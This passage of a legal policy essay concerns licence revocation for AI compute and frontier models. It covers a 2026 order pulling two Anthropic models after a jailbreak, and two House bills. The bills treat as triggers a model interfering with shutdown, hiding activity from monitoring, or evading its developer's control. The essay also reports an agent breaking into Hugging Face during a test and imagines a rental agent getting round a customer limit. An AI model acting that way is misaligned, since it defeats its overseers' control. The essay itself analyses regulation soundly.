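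In August 2025, BIS withdrew standing permissions from companies it had not accused of any breach. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, held validated end-user status that covered American chipmaking equipment for their plants in China. BIS ended that status effective 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In late December, Reuters reported that Washington had approved annual licences for both companies for 2026.

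This was about as gentle as a no-fault withdrawal can be, since the companies had four months' notice and a replacement. Annual licences also let BIS reconsider the risk each year without revoking anything, and a compute regulator could do the same. Yet BIS justified the change partly on the ground that the old arrangement had put American companies at a competitive disadvantage, which is a trade concern. When a power to withdraw licences has no stated standard, an agency can use it for trade purposes as easily as to address a danger.

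### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic wrote that it therefore had to disable both models for all its customers.

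The order was directed at foreigners but affected all users, probably because of how companies sell access to a model. One account may serve a firm with thousands of staff, and the seller seldom knows each user's nationality. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Transformer argues that officials knew this and wanted the models off the market altogether.

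An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The trigger seems to have been a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon apparently reported. Officials feared it would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked until the government's national-security apparatus was "hardened", which might take a few weeks.

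The episode only partly fits danger without fault. Neither account of it mentions any rule that Anthropic broke, and a jailbreak can defeat careful safeguards. But the order came after the company refused a request, and the government was already fighting the company in court over whether to label it a supply-chain risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it gives the Trump administration little benefit of the doubt because of that administration's record of using federal power against opponents.

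A published standard would have helped settle that doubt, but there was none. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The decision also came after customers had started using the models. The condition for lifting the order, as the official described it, was also outside Anthropic's control, because the company could try to fix the jailbreak but couldn't harden the government's computers.

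The legal basis was also open to question. Anthropic could have applied BIS's old reasoning about rented computing power and argued that someone who types questions into a model receives no technology. The government could have replied that some of the answers are controlled technology.

The order also seems to have influenced companies that it didn't bind. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases but declined to publish it. OpenAI might have agreed to wait anyway, but the Center for American Progress argues that a request is hardly voluntary when a rival has just lost its models for refusing one.

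### Two bills that would write the power down

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July would set out when the government may stop a dangerous model and what it owes the company. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also

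- give help that isn't publicly available in making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon,
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer's state of mind is irrelevant to this test. The Secretary may act whether or not the developer can remove the danger, but if it can, the order must describe how.

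The first order is provisional, needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order takes effect, or promptly afterwards if the danger is too imminent to wait. It has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, so one provisional and one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days. The Secretary may renew a final order only on a new finding about the facts at that time.

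The expiry dates are probably the most valuable of these safeguards, because they make an order lapse unless officials act to keep it. Without an end date, officials can leave the order in place by doing nothing, and the company has to persuade the government that the danger has passed.

Court review under the FRONTIER Act is weaker. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, nobody could challenge the provisional order in court except by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order lapse on day 45, no other challenge to it would ever reach a judge. An administration that wanted to hurt a company could therefore block the company's sales for 45 days, though only once on the same facts, and the only check would be a hearing before an official the Secretary chose. For final orders, the court asks only whether the decision was arbitrary, capricious or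 unlawful, which is much easier for the government to satisfy than the fresh hearing that a gun dealer gets.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. This could be a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or pursuing goals that its developer never intended. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The response must be proportionate and can range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down.

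| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Notice before the order | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Not required |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Review inside government | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
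| Review in court | Final orders only, in the federal district court in Washington | Any order, in the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Duty to lift the order | Yes, once the danger has passed | None stated |
| Maximum fine for defying it | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

A company could get into court faster under the Kill Switch Act, but the order against it would have no end date, and the Secretary would have no express duty to lift the order after the company had fixed the fault. A power that combined the Kill Switch Act's early court review with the other bill's expiry dates would be fairer than the power in either bill.

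The two tests would also catch different cases. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used to do harm would probably not count as an incident under the Kill Switch Act, although the Act defines losing control loosely enough that this could be disputed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have acted on the June jailbreak, but only after determining that it threatened harm on the scale in that Act's definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap. In July, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use.

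Fault matters under both bills once a company disobeys. Homeland Security would consider the company's culpability, past violations and good faith when setting a fine, and a minor breach that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it would not count as a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, only someone who willfully violates an order or willfully causes a violation could go to prison.

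Both bills mainly target companies that build or operate models, but either could also bind a compute provider. A FRONTIER Act order also applies to anyone who knows of it and helps the developer carry on, such as a data centre that keeps a suspended training run going. The Kill Switch Act could cover a cloud firm that sells access to a model it hosts, if the firm earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. It would not cover a firm that only rents out chips.

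The FRONTIER Act might take some power away from BIS. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the emergency-order section would be the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one in June would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground, though officials could try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason. The clause covers any federal action that has the effect of limiting a developer's work, so if BIS revoked a data centre's chip licence because of a dangerous model in training there, the developer could argue that the government should have used the emergency procedure.

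Neither bill was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a November hearing and a possible December vote. On 19 November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

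Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that if the bills lapse, their sponsors can reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats will control both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support for frontier-model rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

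### Auditors who could lose a licence without fault

The FRONTIER Act would also create a new licence, for the independent auditors that the largest developers must hire to assess their handling of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's licence on finding that

- the plan it submitted for its audits is materially misleading or inaccurate,
- it has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work,
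- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry,
- a model it verified has failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level,
- new technology has made its methods obsolete, or
- it has failed to meet its duties under the Act.

An auditor could do everything it promised and still lose its licence because the technology had changed. It could also lose its independence because an AI company bought its parent. If a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, the auditor can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An auditor would have no defence if it missed a danger that nobody could have found.

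The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed auditor immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the injured person, or the family of someone who died, proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The auditor could therefore lose its licence without being at fault, but would owe damages only for willful misconduct. This is consistent if damages are for past conduct and a licence depends on whether the auditor can be trusted with future audits.

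Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has advocated this kind of auditing, welcomes the power to revoke a licence when an auditor's work proves inadequate in practice. But revocation seems too severe a response to an obsolete method, which an auditor may be able to replace within weeks. Commerce would also write rules on corrective action, and could use them to give the auditor a deadline to fix the problem before it makes a finding that ends the licence.

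### When a test of danger depends on fault

Regulators often judge how dangerous a company is by its past conduct, so fault can still matter as evidence of danger. Under section 766.24 of the EAR, BIS may issue a temporary denial order without warning the company, for up to 180 days at a time, if the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation counts as imminent if it is either about to happen or very likely. To show that a violation is likely, BIS may point to an earlier one that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent.

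An operator that lost four ownership files in an office move would probably be safe from such an order, but not one whose manager deleted them. Considering fault makes sense here because someone who has hidden one breach is more likely to commit another. Fault can't justify an order in the case of the technician in the cooling plant, because the company has committed no violation from which BIS could predict the next one. BIS would have to show some other sign that a violation was coming, or use its broader power over the licence itself.

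In 2016, Congress narrowed DEA's power to suspend a drug registration before any hearing. DEA may do so if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, a phrase the statute had left undefined. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act defined it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. The threat must also result from the registrant's failure to maintain effective controls against diversion or meet its other obligations. A careless failure is enough, but DEA can no longer use this power against a registrant that has met all its obligations, however dangerous its business has become.

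John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued that the new wording made it almost impossible to suspend a drug distributor. A distributor sells to pharmacies, not patients, so an immediate threat is hard to trace back to it.

Suspensions did fall, but mostly before the law changed. The Washington Post reported that DEA issued 65 immediate suspension orders in fiscal 2011, nine in fiscal 2014 and six in fiscal 2017 by the time it published its count. It also reported that DEA's own lawyers had begun to demand more evidence from investigators during the earlier years. As with ATF's gun-dealer revocations, officials' readiness to use the power seems to have mattered more than the statute's wording. The figures can't show how many suspensions DEA would have sought after 2016 under the old test.

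A compute statute with the 2016 wording would miss much of what export controls are meant to prevent. If a restricted company trains a model on rented chips this year, the harm may come three years later, when its country's army uses the model. The threat is not immediate during training, but by the time it is, suspending the data centre's licence would achieve nothing. Fathom has a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. For chips, the test could be whether the regulator will be unable to take the capability back once the company has it, regardless of when anyone will use it.

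### The cost to an innocent holder

A licence holder who has done nothing wrong is unlikely to be compensated under American law. In 1989, ATF suspended and later revoked permits to import certain semi-automatic rifles, and one importer, Mitchell Arms, sued for its losses. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in 1993. It held that Mitchell Arms had lost no property that the Constitution protects, because its expectation of selling the rifles in the United States had always depended on permits that the government could withdraw. A compute provider whose export licence is revocable without notice would face the same argument.

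Congress has recently been more protective of other permit holders. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), a bill that went to the President in December would limit the government's ability to revoke permits and approvals granted by previous administrations. Investors are presumably less willing to finance a project if its permit might be revoked after an election. Investors in a data centre that costs billions of dollars have the same worry. They can plan much more easily for a 45-day suspension with stated conditions for ending it than for revocation at any time and for any reason.

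No-fault withdrawal may also discourage companies from reporting dangers. If the Malaysian operator itself discovers that its technician works for a military institute, it could lose the licence by telling BIS but would lose almost nothing by dismissing him quietly. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem for the largest developers by requiring an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but a data centre abroad has no such auditor. BIS would be more likely to hear about the technician if it promised in advance to restore the licence once he was gone and the company had checked what he could have copied.

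## What counts as willful when the licence holder is a company

A regulator that revokes a licence solely because of danger can ignore the holder's state of mind. Most other revocation rules depend on it to some degree. American statutes usually express it with the word "willful", whose meaning ranges from knowing that an act is illegal to only intending the act. Willfulness is harder to judge in a company, because several employees may each know part of what happened without any of them knowing all of it.

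### From knowing the law to intending the act

The most demanding meanings of "willful" come from criminal law. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), Sillasse Bryan had sold pistols on Brooklyn street corners without a dealer's licence. He got them through buyers in Ohio who made false statements for him, and he assured them that he would file off the serial numbers. He argued that he had not acted willfully, because nobody had shown that he knew of the federal licensing requirement. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and his promise about the serial numbers was good evidence that he did.

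The Court requires more when a statute is so technical that it could catch people doing apparently innocent things. In some tax prosecutions, the government must show that the defendant knew of the specific provision. A rule that adds up TPP across "linked data centers" is about as technical as tax law, and renting out chips is not inherently suspicious. A provider facing criminal charges could therefore argue that prosecutors must prove it knew of the threshold.

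Civil law usually requires less. *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) held that a willful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act includes a reckless one. A company is reckless if its reading of the law carries a much greater risk of violation than a merely careless reading would. The Act requires an insurer to notify customers if it charges them more because of a credit report. Safeco had sent no notices to two new customers because it thought the duty didn't apply to a first policy. The Supreme Court decided that Safeco had misread the Act but had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the text, a trial judge had accepted it, and no appeals court or agency had given authoritative guidance against it.

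This would protect an operator that counts unrelated Chinese customers separately towards the 12-million threshold, especially if it documents its method, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise. Under *Safeco*, it wouldn't matter if the operator's own staff believed that the customers counted together, as long as the other reading was objectively reasonable. But in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government, the Supreme Court looked at what the company itself believed at the time. The *SuperValu* approach seems better for a compute licence, because otherwise a provider could act against its own understanding of the rule and have a lawyer find a reasonable reading afterwards.

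Courts have applied *Safeco* to civil penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act. In *United States v. Horowitz* (2020), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a couple had acted recklessly, and therefore willfully, in failing to report their Swiss bank accounts. They said they had relied on what friends told them, but they had never asked their accountant. The Treasury bureau that enforces the Act against banks also treats both reckless disregard and willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, as willful.

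Firearms law falls between *Bryan* and *Safeco*. Most appeals courts require ATF to show that the dealer knew of a legal duty and either purposely disregarded it or was plainly indifferent to it. A dealer need not know that a particular form is wrong, but ATF can't revoke a licence over a duty the dealer had never heard of, however obvious it was. When the Supreme Court reviewed older licensing cases in *Bryan*, it found several definitions of willfulness. The Seventh Circuit, for example, had said that a dealer who intentionally does a prohibited act violates the law willfully, even if the dealer relied on wrong advice.

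Securities law still uses a definition close to that one. Michael Wonsover, a stockbroker, sold unregistered shares for his customers and said he had relied on others, including a department of his own firm, to clear the sales. In *Wonsover v. SEC* (2000), the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's finding that he had acted willfully. He had meant to sell the shares, and it didn't matter whether he knew the sales broke a rule.

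The same court set a limit in *Robare Group v. SEC* (2019). An investment adviser had not properly disclosed that a broker paid it when its clients bought certain funds. The SEC found the adviser negligent and also found that it had "willfully" omitted the information from its filings. The court rejected the second finding because a person can't intentionally omit something through negligence.

Because *Wonsover* and *Robare* differ, the wording of an ownership-check rule could determine whether a careless provider's violation is willful, and drafters could miss this. If a compute statute says that a provider "shall verify" who owns each customer, a provider that forgets has committed an omission, which is not willful under *Robare*. If the statute instead says that no provider may give access to an unverified customer, the violation is the act of giving access, which the provider did on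 purpose, so it is willful under *Wonsover*.

Communications law avoids some of these difficulties because 47 U.S.C. 312 lets the FCC revoke a station's licence for "willful or repeated" violations. Willful means conscious and deliberate, whether or not the holder intended to break a rule. Repeated means more than once or, if the violation is continuous, for more than one day. The FCC can therefore revoke a licence over a two-day lapse that nobody intended, though it is not required to.

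### A disputed rule from 2023

A current dispute shows how much these definitions differ. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS wrote that a control dating from 2023 already required a licence in some remote-access cases. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads the control to cover chips for a data centre where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS added that the control had never been narrower and that companies in violation should report themselves.

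The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects this to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service. BIS's earlier opinions had put such services outside the EAR. According to CM Trade Law (2026), BIS's May 2026 guidance said the 2023 requirement did not oblige bona fide operators acting consistently with the EAR to stop using their chips.

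A supplier that shipped chips to a Singapore data centre in 2024, knowing that the centre's main customer was Chinese, would not have acted willfully under *Bryan*. Even if BIS's reading of the 2023 control is right, the supplier did not know that the shipment was unlawful. Nor would it have been reckless under *Safeco*, because BIS's published advice supported the supplier's reading of the control. Under *Wonsover* it would have acted willfully, because it meant to ship the chips. Revoking a licence on that basis would punish a company for believing its regulator, which is a strong reason not to use the *Wonsover* definition for revocation.

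### How inspectors prove willfulness

ATF seldom has a confession or an incriminating email, so it usually proves willfulness from its own files. An inspector goes through the regulations with the dealer, who signs an acknowledgement. If the inspector finds violations, the dealer receives a written report and perhaps a warning letter. At the next inspection, ATF looks for the same errors.

By 1980, courts were already inferring that dealers knew the rules from the instructions and warnings they had received. In *Powers* (1980), a Florida case cited in *Bryan*, inspectors visited a dealer on 31 August 1976, pointed out many violations, explained his duties, and gave him a pamphlet and a copy of the regulations. The court concluded that he knew his obligations from that date. In *Stein's* (1980), the Seventh Circuit relied on similar facts. The government had instructed the shop's staff, who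 acknowledged that they understood the rules, and violations continued despite repeated warnings.

A later appeal, *RSM v. Herbert* (2006), deals with the hardest part, which is proving indifference as well as knowledge. ATF had found hundreds of violations at Valley Gun, a Baltimore shop that it had warned several times. The Fourth Circuit said, as ATF's 2024 order does, that a few errors may not be willful, but that a court may infer plain indifference if they continue or increase despite repeated warnings.

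One willful violation is enough to revoke a licence, as the Fourth Circuit confirmed in *American Arms International v. Herbert* (2009). The long lists of violations in these cases serve mainly as evidence of the dealer's attitude, so ATF needs fewer violations when it has better evidence. In *Perri* (1981), it was enough that the dealer knew that a strawman sale, in which one person buys a gun for another, would break the law.

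Past warnings are good evidence that a holder knew its duty but weaker evidence that it didn't care. Suppose a compute provider has 1,000 customers and lacks ownership records for 40. BIS warns it, and a year later it lacks records for 4. It has repeated the violation, but the 90% drop is evidence against indifference. If the number had risen to 60, the case for indifference would be much stronger. A compute regulator should therefore compare error rates before and after a warning, and not treat every recurrence as willful.

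The November 2026 rule will create this kind of evidence from the start. Suppliers must send a written notice about changes of use with unlicensed shipments, and the notice must refer to BIS's know-your-customer guidance. An operator that receives one can't easily claim later that it had never heard of the duty. BIS can also tell a company directly, by letter, that particular exports need a licence, as WilmerHale explain. Such a letter would remove most doubt about what the company knew, provided it reached somebody responsible.

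### Whose knowledge is the company's?

Suppose a customer of the Malaysian operator rents four racks of Nvidia's GB200 system. By the National Law Review's estimate, these supply about 10.4 million TPP, so the customer is under the threshold. A salesman learns over dinner that a company in Shenzhen has bought the customer. The compliance officer knows the threshold, but her file still shows a Singaporean owner. An engineer switches on a fifth rack after a routine request. This takes the total to about 13 million TPP and puts the operator over the threshold, though none of the three employees knows it.

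*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) suggests that an operator knows what its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows all of it. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank didn't file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The First Circuit approved, reasoning that a company that divides up its work shouldn't escape liability just because each employee knows only one part.

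The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a False Claims Act case. It objected that combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different employees could make a company liable for fraud even though nobody in it had a guilty mind.

These decisions can be reconciled because *Bank of New England* treated willfulness as a separate question from knowledge, and accepted that a jury could infer willfulness from the organisation's flagrant indifference. The same division would work for compute licences. BIS could combine what the salesman, the compliance officer and the engineer knew to decide whether the operator should have stopped the fifth rack. To call the violation willful, it would need more, such as evidence that one manager had all three facts, or that the company had ignored warnings that its sales staff had no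 way to report a change of owner.

BIS's guidance on its knowledge standard warns firms that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, and that failing to set up procedures for passing such knowledge to senior staff may be a form of "self-blinding". But the guidance states that it doesn't change or interpret the EAR, so a company could dispute how much weight it carries.

The case is difficult when the employee who knows about the violations is the one whose job is to prevent them. Timothy Gormley managed export controls at Amplifier Research, an American electronics company. He invented licence numbers, authorised exports before BIS had granted licences and lied to colleagues about which exports needed one. He received 42 months in prison. BIS also charged the company with acting with knowledge of the illegal exports, and settled for an audit and a suspended $500,000 fine.

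Export Law Blog objected that the EAR never specify when a company knows something. It also objected that BIS had not alleged that senior managers ignored any red flags, only that the company never audited its export compliance while Gormley managed it. One reader of the blog replied that the lack of audits might be willful avoidance of the facts. That seems to stretch the phrase, because avoiding a fact normally requires some suspicion that it exists. A company that never audits its compliance manager is negligent, and perhaps reckless if it handles dangerous goods.

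Whose knowledge counts may not matter much when the penalty is a fine, since BIS can suspend the fine, as it did for Amplifier Research. But revocation would have put Gormley's colleagues out of business because he had deceived them. A compute statute could count the knowledge of directors, senior managers and the compliance officer as the company's, except when the compliance officer hid the violation from the others. To rely on the exception, the company would have to show that it had audited the officer's work, and Amplifier Research could not have shown this.

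### Knowledge under the EAR

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists and "awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will occur. BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. The standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches one that American anti-bribery law has used since 1988, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. In bribery cases, it stops companies from paying an agent while deliberately not asking where the money goes.

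In 2004, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed broadening its definition of knowledge by adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". A company could then have been treated as knowing something it had carelessly failed to notice. BIS never adopted the change, so in principle carelessness alone still doesn't count as knowledge.

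BIS has since achieved some of the same effect by announcing what companies should regard as highly probable. In May 2025 it warned companies about Chinese chips on the grounds that the chips had probably needed a licence during design or production. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) describes this as the first presumption of its kind. Anyone who used such chips after reading the warning would struggle to deny that they knew of the risk.

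The November 2026 rule's presumption against suppliers is stronger, because a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers is enough to trigger it. The supplier could look for the answer elsewhere, such as in company registers or a bank's records, or it could apply for a licence or cancel the sale. The rule provides only for resolving the doubt before shipping, so it is unclear whether a supplier that ships anyway can defend itself by showing later that none of the customers was restricted.

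This presumption concerns facts about the customer, not the supplier's attitude to the law. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Bryan*: a "knowing" violation normally requires knowledge of the facts, and a willful one also requires a guilty state of mind. A supplier that overlooks the data centre's refusal because the email went to a former employee may have knowledge under the rule. If it ships without a licence, it has violated the EAR carelessly, not willfully. If its compliance officer reads the refusal, understands the rule and approves the shipment anyway, the violation is willful under nearly every definition.

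A compute statute that allowed revocation for "knowing" violations and used the EAR's definition would blur the distinction between presumed knowledge and willfulness. A supplier could then lose its licence because another company stayed silent. Drafters who want to limit revocation to willful violations would need to state that presumed knowledge can establish the violation but not the willfulness.

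### When software does the act

Operators increasingly let software agents run parts of their business. Suppose the Malaysian operator uses an agent to rent out idle chips. At 2 a.m. the agent switches on a fifth GB200 rack for a customer the operator knows is Chinese-owned, and at 8 a.m. it switches the rack off. The customer has about 13 million TPP for those six hours, and no employee asked for this or saw it happen.

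Under *Bryan*, there is no willful violation, because no person knew that anything unlawful was happening. The result under *Wonsover* is less clear, because somebody meant to let the agent rent out racks, though nobody meant it to rent that rack to that customer. Under the communications statute, six hours on one night would be neither deliberate nor repeated. If the agent did it again the next night, the violation would be repeated, which would put the licence at risk even if the staff still hadn't noticed.

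Courts have little experience with such cases, but Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold coins at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The exchange argued that the program's owner must have known that the other traders had made a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the program, and found that he had not had such a mistake in mind. The case was about contracts, but its approach seems sensible for licences too, because a program's output is evidence of what the people behind it wanted or were prepared to risk.

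Whether a compute provider's violation was willful would then depend mainly on the recklessness standard in *Safeco*. BIS could ask who gave the agent authority to assign chips, whether they set a limit for restricted customers, and how they tested that limit. A provider that knew the customer was Chinese-owned and set no limit took an obvious risk, since a limit on that account would have prevented the breach. A provider that set a limit, tested it and received an alert when the agent got round it has a much better defence. AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation in 2026, so providers can't easily argue that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

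If the provider also uses the agent to screen customers, the agent may log that a customer seems to have a Chinese parent company, and nobody may read the log. A human screener's knowledge could count as the company's. It would be odd if the company knew less because it had replaced the screener with software, so a statute should treat a screening agent's findings as known to the company. That would settle whether the company had notice of the customer's owner, but whether its failure to read the log was willful would still depend on the people who left it unread.

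### Six months of skipped checks

Suppose the Malaysian operator's licence requires it to check who owns each new customer before granting access. On 1 March, BIS sends the operator a letter saying that it has not been making these checks, and the head of compliance signs for the letter. Over the next six months, the operator takes on nine customers without checking any of them, because the compliance team is short of staff and sales are brisk. Nobody has shown that any of the nine is restricted. The last column of the table assumes the same facts, except that BIS never sent the letter.

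| Meaning of "willful" | After the written warning | Without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the act was unlawful (*Bryan*) | Willful if the head of compliance knew that the checks were still not happening | Probably not willful |
| Reckless (*Safeco*) | Willful | Arguable, if the licence condition was clear |
| Plainly indifferent to a known duty (firearms appeals) | Willful, unless the operator made a real effort to start checking | Only if other evidence shows that it knew of the duty |
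| Intended the act (*Wonsover*) | Willful if the violation is giving access to unchecked customers | The same |
| Intended the omission (*Robare*) | Willful only if somebody chose to leave out the checks | The same, but harder to prove |
| Willful or repeated (47 U.S.C. 312) | Grounds for revocation as a repeated violation | The same |
| Reckless or willfully blind (Bank Secrecy Act, civil) | Willful | Arguable, as under *Safeco* |

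The warning matters most under the recklessness and plain-indifference standards, where it turns an uncertain case into a fairly easy one. It makes no difference under the communications statute, which would allow revocation after the second unchecked customer. The *Robare* standard is the most favourable to the operator, because BIS would need an email or a witness to show that somebody had decided to skip the checks. Six months of inaction after a signed letter would itself be some evidence of a decision, though.

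The operator would also have a reasonable defence under the firearms standard if it had advertised for compliance staff in March and checked five of the nine customers by August. If it had only forwarded the letter to a busy colleague, it would look much like the dealers who kept making the same errors after ATF's visits.

None of this shows that the operator had "knowledge" of restricted use under the EAR. The operator learned from the letter that it had a duty to check, but not who owned the nine customers. If one of those customers paid from a bank in Shenzhen, the operator might have been aware of a high probability that the customer was Chinese-owned. Without such a sign, BIS would have a strong case that the operator willfully broke a licence condition, but a weak case that it knowingly served a restricted company.

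The result also depends on who received the letter. If a receptionist had signed for it and put it in the wrong tray, the case under *Bryan* would fail, and the case for plain indifference would be much weaker. BIS could easily avoid this problem by addressing its warnings to a named senior officer and requiring a signed reply that gives a date for completing the checks.

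## Whether poor records predict diversion

Even if BIS proves that the Malaysian operator ignored its duty to check customers, it won't have shown that any of the operator's computing power reached a restricted company. The case for revoking licences over bad records is stronger if holders with bad records are also more likely to divert chips or access. The best data on this are about guns, because police recover many diverted guns and can often trace them to the dealer who first sold them.

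### Which dealers' guns turn up in crimes

Almost every gun used in a crime in the United States starts out in the legal market and leaves some paper trail, according to ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000). When police recover a gun, ATF can trace it by using its serial number to follow it from the manufacturer through the wholesaler to the dealer, whose records should name the first buyer.

In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States*, ATF (2000) matched firearm traces from 1998 to the 83,272 gun shops and pawnbrokers then in business. About 86% had no traces that year, and a small group accounted for most of the traces.

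| Traces to the dealer in 1998 | Dealers | Share of all dealers | Share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 11,947 | 14.3% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 1,020 | 1.2% | 57.4% |
| 25 or more | 332 | 0.4% | 39.6% |
| 50 or more | 132 | 0.2% | 27.2% |

ATF warned that a trace doesn't necessarily mean the dealer did anything illegal, so the traces don't prove that about a thousand dealers were arming criminals. A dealer may have unknowingly sold the gun to a straw purchaser, or a thief may have stolen it from an honest buyer.

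Large shops will also have more traces because they sell more guns. Suppose police trace one in every 500 guns each shop sells. A shop that sells 10,000 guns will have 20 traces, while one that sells 50 will probably have none, even if both are equally careful. ATF found that some dealers with many traces, selling 6,000 to 15,000 guns a year, had no compliance problems.

ATF's figures don't clearly show whether dealers with more traces kept worse records. In a random sample of inspections in 1998, 45% of pawnbrokers and 30% of other dealers had broken some rule, though many of the violations were minor. Pawnbrokers were also more likely to have at least one trace (32% against 12%). But among businesses that had sold 50 or more guns in the previous year, other dealers were more likely than pawnbrokers to be in violation (over half against about 30%).

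From October 1998, ATF told its inspectors to choose which dealers to inspect based on traces and other signs of trafficking. It reviewed 1,700 inspections from the following fiscal year and found that slightly less than 25% had led to a citation. These inspections found violations less often than the random sample did, though they should have found them more often if dealers with many traces also kept poor records. This is only weak evidence against a link, because inspectors may have applied different standards in the two sets of inspections.

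In 2000, ATF inspected 1,012 dealers that had many guns traced to them or hadn't cooperated with trace requests. It found 3,338 violations, about 3.3 per dealer, according to *Protecting the Public* (2001), an audit by the inspector general of the Treasury, which then housed ATF. ATF reported that the inspections also let it complete 1,336 unresolved traces. But there was no comparison group of ordinary dealers. ATF had also chosen some of these dealers because they failed to answer questions about their records, so their poor records aren't surprising.

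### How often dealers traffic guns themselves

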